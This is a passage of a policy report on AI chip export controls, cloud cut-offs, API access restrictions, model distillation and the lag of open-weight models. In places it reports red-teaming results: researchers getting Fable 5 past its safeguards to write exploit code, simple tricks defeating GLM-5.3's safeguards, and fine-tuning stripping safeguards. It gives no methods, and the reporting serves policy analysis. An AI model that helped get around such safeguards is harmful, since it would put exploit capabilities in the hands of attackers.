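In 2026 US policymakers revived the idea in a narrower form, to keep computing power from China. The January terms for H200 sales included checks on remote users, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That month the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Act would extend export controls to remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre over a network.

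### The rule of November 2026

For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. In May 2026, BIS repeated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to buy chips, but it did not make data centres stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

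BIS changed its policy with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Stan reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule regulates chip exports rather than rental contracts. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Data centres and chip exporters must look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS decides each application individually.

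Morrison Foerster points out that an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer later also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase of the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS can deny a Malaysian company its next chips, but it cannot switch off the company's servers. Washington's power over foreign-owned clouds therefore depends on its control of the chip supply.

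The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia stays in the United States, so the new licence requirement does not appear to apply even if a Chinese company rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer basis for dealing with such cases.

The rule requires a licence for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if suppliers meet reporting requirements. So Amazon can equip a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without the licence that a local company such as YTL would need. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones and may increase the share of the market that Washington controls directly.

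BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories. The factories must presume that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence. BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights.

The rule puts pressure on governments as well as firms. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licences or a lower status in the export control system. Unlike the FATF, BIS does not explain in its summary of the rule how it will judge whether a country has fallen short or how that country could regain its status.

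### How much computing power stays below the threshold

The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia gives the H100's speed for 8-bit operations as 1,979 trillion per second, so its TPP is 15,832, and 758 of them reach the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips:

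| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | About 86 |

That much computing power is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, so 758 H100s would need about five months. Training a frontier model would take much longer. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's order.

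A Chinese developer could try to rent just under the threshold from several companies. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This should catch most attempts to train one large model across several sites, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is easier to split up because each site can answer its own users without contacting the others, so the rule is likely to limit training more than everyday use.

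The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, is also hard to police because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To tell which task a customer is running, an operator would have to examine the customer's work more closely than most contracts allow.

### First effects in Malaysia

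Malaysia is the main test of the rule so far. Data centres and cloud services made up 35 percent of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data-centre business, fell as much as 19 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

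Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that data centres should follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates a few days later, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. This instruction went further than the Entity List, which covers only American goods and technology. Banks similarly do more than the FATF asks when it grey-lists a country.

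Investors have become more careful too. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that money had not left the market, but that projects relying on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funds. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, and it will be hard to check before the 90 days end.

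In November, Trump announced a separate plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) cites an estimate by Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, that this could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity. The plan would bring more of the world's AI computing power to the United States, but it works against the advantage that the BIS rule gives American companies in Johor. Malaysia would also have less to lose by offending Washington if American companies were leaving anyway.

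On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Alibaba and its competitors could respond by renting smaller amounts from more companies, applying for licences or moving work onto Chinese chips.

### When Microsoft cut customers off

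The best-known cloud cut-offs involved email and office software, not AI chips. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Anyone under US jurisdiction who gave him technological support risked a fine or prison. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

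Microsoft disputed part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said only that the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of its sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns a single official and the other the whole court, but it remains unclear who decided to disconnect the official. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

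On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that it had paid for the services, had received no warning, and was not subject to European sanctions under Indian or American law. Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July, before the court ruled, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

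The refinery kept running during those eight days, and Nayara moved its email to the Indian company Rediff. Microsoft had apparently acted because it was concerned about its own legal position in Europe, much as a bank would. But it reversed the decision under pressure from a lawsuit, even though Nayara was still under sanctions and had not changed its business. Control over cloud services is not much use for enforcing a standard if customers can regain access by suing.

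In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had confirmed parts of the report from its own business records, without reading the customer's data. The case shows that a provider may know little about how a large customer uses its services until someone else reports it. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

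Russia's case is closer to the exclusion of a whole country. Microsoft told Russian companies that it would suspend dozens of its cloud products in March 2024, when an EU ban on supplying business management software took full effect. Russian firms had already spent two years moving to domestic providers such as Yandex.

### Europe's search for sovereign clouds

The dispute over Khan's email came when European governments were already worried about depending on American technology. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French consent. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies that receive a valid US order for data must hand it over, even if it is stored abroad.

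A "sovereign cloud" is designed to stay under the control of the customer's own country or region, though governments disagree about how much control is required. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions, with bidders graded partly on their exposure to foreign law. By then, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from about $7 billion in 2025 to almost $13 billion in 2026.

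American companies are competing for this money. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with staff in the EU and a planned investment of €7.8 billion. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. Both companies are attempting the kind of restraint that persuades customers to stay in Clayton and colleagues' model. But a company cannot make such a promise for the US government, and critics object that Amazon's European cloud still has an American parent.

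The American providers' hold on Europe has weakened little so far. European companies' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Leaving the American providers is slow and expensive, and most customers have never been threatened.

### What a country can build for itself

Unlike a dollar system, a data centre is something a country can build for itself and use immediately, without anyone else having to join. It can be small, since 1,000 H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, which almost any country with a reliable grid can supply.

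To deny a medium-sized country AI computing power, a coalition would have to both stop chip sales and close its clouds to the country. Otherwise, the government could buy chips and run them at home, or the country's companies could rent what they needed abroad. The coalition would also have to persuade or force independent operators in places like Johor to refuse the country's business. The November rule does something like this for Chinese companies. BIS could in principle add other countries to the rule, but it would need far more staff to check every large customer's ownership.

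Ordinary cloud services may give a coalition more leverage than AI chips, at least at first. A developer who rents Nvidia chips from one company can usually move its software and model to another company's Nvidia chips within days or weeks. A tax office, by contrast, may have spent ten years building its databases, logins and payroll around one provider's proprietary products. If that provider closed the account, the office might be unable to work the next morning, and moving everything could take a year or more even with full access to the data.

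If European providers supply 15 percent of Europe's cloud market and the three big American providers supply 70 percent, the three hold about 82 percent of the foreign supply. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, losing them would make foreign cloud services about 1.4 times as expensive if these are as easy to replace as the default value for services implies, and about 9 times as expensive if they are as hard to replace as finance. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth in the first months, while the lower one may be reasonable after several years of adjustment.

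The harm from losing ordinary cloud services would fade because nobody controls the supply of ordinary servers as tightly as the supply of AI chips. Russian companies could move to Yandex because Yandex could get the hardware. Losing AI computing power would disrupt most countries less in the first week, but it would be harder to replace.

A coalition would also find it hard to justify such a cut-off over an AI standard. Shutting down hospitals and schools because a government had not adopted rules for testing frontier models would be far out of proportion, and even US sanctions on Iran exempt some cloud services that help ordinary people communicate. A narrower measure that stopped only large rentals of AI chips, leaving email and databases running, would be easier to defend. It would affect the developers the standard is meant to govern, but a government with few such developers might hardly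 notice it.

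## Access to the strongest models through their developers

Most organisations that use AI do not rent chips. A software company in Nairobi that wants a chatbot for its customers can pay OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for each request it sends to one of their models through an API. The developer sends back only the answers, so the chatbot fails at once if the developer stops accepting requests.

### What a developer can see and refuse

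Each request includes a key that identifies a paying account. Before the model runs, the developer's software can check the account, the country the request seems to come from and the payment method. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it blocks people who pay with a card or account from a country it does not serve.

A developer can also refuse particular uses, because it receives the full text of every request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time. If someone appears to be asking the Claude Fable 5 model for help with a cyberattack, a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can look for misuse.

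A sanction against a country depends on identifying that country's users, which is the part of enforcement that AI developers do worst. A developer can read a customer's requests but may not know who the customer is, especially if the requests come through another company's app. A New York bank, by contrast, knows the names on a payment but often little about what the money is for. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to shut out foreigners, the company had no reliable way to tell who was foreign, so it shut out everyone.

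### Countries and owners on the outside

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it offers its API. It does not include China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela. Google's similar list for its Gemini models also excludes China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran, but includes Venezuela. OpenAI serves Myanmar, which is on the FATF's black list but is not on Google's list. Neither company explains its choices country by country, so an excluded government has no action plan to complete. Google suggests that people in countries not on its list try Gemini through its cloud platform, Vertex AI.

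For years OpenAI loosely enforced its list of supported countries. In June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing start-up Zhipu offered free usage to customers who switched to their models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, continued to serve eligible Chinese customers from data centres outside mainland China.

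Anthropic went further in September 2025 by excluding companies based on who owns them. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic feared that such subsidiaries could be forced to share data with Chinese authorities, or could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The Decoder called it the first such policy at a major US AI company. Export law did not require it.

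Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had "quietly flourished in China" among technology companies and start-ups that got around the ban. Anthropic then began asking some customers for a government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves. The co-founder of one Beijing start-up lost access to Claude's coding tool the same week, though he did not know whether the new policy was the reason.

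### Mythos Preview and the value of a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

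Organisations elsewhere soon asked for the same access. British banks were among the first, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quotes the company's regional head promising it within days. Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing for it by 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Germany's chief banking supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted the European Commission and European governments to approach Anthropic or the US government directly, as The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports. Most European banks lacked the access that let JPMorganChase search its own systems for security flaws with the best tool available.

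Washington had no published procedure for deciding who got the model, but it influenced the decision. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the small trade site TeckNexus, adds that the European Commission was told it would need US permission. Japan's largest banks were reportedly about to get access in May, after a visit by the US Treasury secretary. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

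The American launch partners therefore had a lead of about eight weeks over most foreign organisations. By the end of that period, the first participants had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Organisations without access partly benefited too, because fixing a flaw in Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. A bank without access mainly lost the chance to use the model to examine software that only it uses.

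General release ended only part of this advantage. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards. Anyone in a supported country could now use the model for ordinary programming or research, but its hacking capabilities stayed restricted. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to professionals who pass its checks.

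How long such a lead lasts also depends on competitors. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helps in practice with discovering them. So a state that controlled access to such a model could withhold perhaps half a year to a year of progress in one skill. That delay would matter a great deal to a bank under attack that year, but a government deciding whether to adopt a burdensome standard could wait for competing models.

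### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but disabled both models for all customers that day.

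The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting the flaw. Officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When Anthropic repeated the test, every other model it tried could write the same code, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, foreigners could get from a Chinese company any dangerous capability that the order denied them.

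On 26 June Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier and wider testing of new models. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

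A developer can thus restore access very quickly. But Anthropic had to satisfy Washington, and foreign users could do nothing to speed up the process. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a British member of parliament who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Britain had broken no standard, and its AI Security Institute had even helped test the model's safeguards before release.

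The legal basis was also weak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a type of letter it never sent Nvidia about Megaspeed. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

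Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether an API request is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The Remote Access Security Act might give a future order a stronger legal basis if it becomes law.

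Some of the foreign reaction fit what Clayton and colleagues' model would predict when a dominant state uses its power without warning. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Foreign banks began looking for additional suppliers, according to the Risk.net article *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.

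Singapore's government was calmer when asked in parliament how it would secure access in future. Its digital ministry replied that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these are a small part of demand and capable models are already available for most other uses (MDDI (2026)). It plans to work with several providers. Singapore had reason not to sound alarmed, since it depends heavily on trade with the United States, but its assessment is plausible because most of what a tax office or a customer service department wants from AI does not need the newest model.

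### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Suppose a developer sends a strong model 100,000 mathematics problems, saves the worked solutions, and adjusts its own model until it tends to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but its own model gains some of the strong model's skill. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

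A customer of an AI model can keep the model's answers and use them to become less dependent on the supplier, which amounts to a form of stockpiling. Payments have no equivalent, since a bank that has sent a thousand payments through New York has learned nothing that would help it clear dollars by itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models:

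| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. Anthropic used internet addresses and other technical records to attribute the accounts to the three companies, and outsiders cannot check those records.

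DeepSeek's own published work suggests how useful this many exchanges could be. In January 2025 the company trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced by its R1 model, and made them much better at mathematics and programming. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times as large, so the alleged copying could have helped it a good deal. DeepSeek's is less than a fifth as large and would have been a useful supplement at most. The copying would also have been cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens. Even at $125 per million tokens, the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's output, these would cost $4 million, while developing a frontier model can cost billions.

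A developer that distills a stronger model still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on, and it mostly gains the skills it thought to ask about. When the original improves, the developer has to collect more answers from it. Distillation shortens the period in which exclusion harms the developer, but doesn't end its dependence on the original.

In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with AI companies and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill that would identify the culprits and allow sanctions against them. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said China takes protecting intellectual property seriously. Other critics pointed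 out that American developers had trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing without asking.

Chatham House recommends controls on who may query frontier models and at what scale, in addition to controls on chips and cloud computing. But a company testing its new product may send a million similar requests, just as someone trying to copy the model might. Stricter limits will catch more copying but will also drive away some honest customers.

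### When a developer and its government disagree

AI developers have views about how people use their models, and these views can bring them into conflict with their own government. Banks in New York seldom have such views about what a foreign customer should be allowed to buy.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The White House still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, and by mid-April was discussing its use in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reports that two weeks later the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies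 get around the designation.

The courts have not resolved the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

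The Pentagon, like Philippe, objects to relying on a model that someone else can change or withdraw. If the US military sees a danger in depending on an American company, a foreign ministry has at least as much reason to worry, since it has to trust both the company and Washington.

Competition between developers also limits what any one of them can do. While European banks were waiting for Mythos Preview, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and member states to offer the company's support, according to Payment Expert (2026).

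Suppose one developer supplies 30 percent of a country's foreign AI models and all American developers together supply 90 percent. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, if models are as easy to replace as ordinary goods, losing the one developer makes foreign models about 7 percent more expensive, and losing all the American developers makes them about 60 percent more expensive. If models are as hard to replace as finance, the first loss raises the cost by about 58 percent and the second makes it 19 times as high. The lower figures seem more realistic for everyday tasks, since a programmer can often move an application to another developer's API within days.

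Only a government could make all American developers refuse to serve a country at once. In June the US government acted against one company, Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Anthropic's foreign customers could still use OpenAI's models.

### Measured against the six conditions

Model access is most like dollar clearing in that users depend on it continuously. They need the developer's servers for every new answer, and the June order took effect within hours. Developers also enforce restrictions themselves, partly because a Chinese customer may become a competitor. But they have less to fear from a mistake than banks do. No AI company has yet paid a penalty close to the $9 billion that BNP Paribas paid for serving prohibited customers.

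Control over the strongest models is only moderately concentrated. Washington has authority over the companies that develop them, but the legal basis for using it is unsettled, and it has no authority over Chinese developers. The greatest weakness of this chokepoint is that users have good substitutes, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months and keep working when an API closes. Developers can see in detail what people ask their models but have poor information about who those people are.

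A developer would have no technical difficulty reopening a country's accounts on the day its government adopted a standard. A club of states would have to write that standard and get the companies to apply it equally, because each company now keeps its own list of countries and can change it at any time.

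## Open-weight models as a way around exclusion

A user of an open-weight model, unlike an API customer, needs the developer only once, to get the file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. A university in Nairobi with a one-gigabit connection could download the file in just over three hours, then run the model on its own chips with free software.

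From then on, Moonshot sees none of the university's requests and has no account to close. It can take the file off its website, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. A licence may forbid some uses, but Moonshot would have to find out about them before it could sue. A government that wanted to exclude the university would have no intermediary to order or fine.

Safeguards are just as hard to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Sometimes no retraining is needed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), simple tricks got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of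 the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but others can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

Many people use open models through an app or a hosting company, which can see their requests and block them from the service. But a blocked customer can move to another host and get the same model.

### How many months behind

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on some test and find when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, since it grows by a day every day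 until someone publishes a better open model.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks, eight of which have non-public questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

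| Source and measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

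The difference between public and private benchmarks is worrying because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. If open developers do this more, or choose training data to suit the best-known benchmarks, the lower figures overstate how good their models are. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart.

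A lag in months is also a poor guide to how much better the best closed model is. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the newly released Fable 5 had already reached 60, according to the blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). All these estimates compare open-weight models only with closed models that customers can use. Developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and the lag behind those is longer.

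For most purposes, the lag is probably between three and ten months. It doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

Hacking is the best-documented case of closed models losing their lead. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran in July, partly on the model's ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But by the end of September, Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. In less than six months, anyone could download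 a model with a capability that Anthropic had offered to selected organisations and that European banks had lobbied to get.

### Who publishes the models and who uses them

Four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the leading open models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, it was about six months behind the best closed models, roughly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Public bodies in other countries have released smaller models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters.

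Chinese models are also ahead in downloads. They accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American models, according to a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. But download counts are a weak measure of use, because a hosting company can serve a million people from one copy, while a student may download ten models and never run them.

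The number of tokens a model processes is a better measure. Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). On OpenRouter, a similar service, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open, and Mozilla counts seven of those as Chinese. Both services attract developers who like to compare prices and switch models. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in these figures, so the open share of all use must be a good deal lower.

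For countries under sanctions or export controls, the best evidence is an estimate of DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025. The figures for China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for Iran and Syria from ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026):

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share |
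|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | About 25% |
| Syria | About 23% |

OpenAI does not offer its API in any of these countries, and DeepSeek has evidently filled much of the gap. It is popular partly because it is the default chatbot on many phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. But Microsoft bases its estimates on data from people's devices, which mostly reflect visits to DeepSeek's free chatbot and miss people who run downloaded weights themselves. The chatbot's users still depend on a foreign company's servers, now Chinese instead of American, and DeepSeek could close their accounts or be told to by Beijing.

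### Ordinary tasks, frontier tasks and training

Whether a lag of several months matters depends on the work. Dheeraj Pandey, head of the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open and frontier models reach almost the same accuracy on his company's benchmark of office tasks. Programming is harder, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They add that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. If they are right, open models became a serious substitute only in mid-2026.

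Closed models still lead on tasks that require expert judgement or involve very long documents. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 percent. A ministry could work around this by splitting its documents into shorter pieces. An intelligence agency defending its networks against attackers who use the newest model might not be able to wait half a year for an open model to catch up.

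Published weights also help a country that wants to train models much less than one that wants to use them. Adapting an existing model is cheap. A Montreal group trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen further on 20 African languages, but the result still depends on Alibaba's original, and the group will have to repeat the work when a much better model comes out. Building a competitive model from scratch takes thousands of chips and a team that knows how to use them, and as Gomes points out, being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train its own.

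### What it would cost to run Kimi K3

Suppose a government wants to run Kimi K3 on its own chips after losing access to every American API. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the compressed model and its working data. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that each of its servers, with eight H800s, produced about 14,800 tokens a second running a model about a quarter of Kimi K3's size. The B300 is much faster than the H800, but Kimi K3 is larger and the government's engineers would be less skilled than DeepSeek's, so 5,000 tokens a second is a reasonable guess for the government's server.

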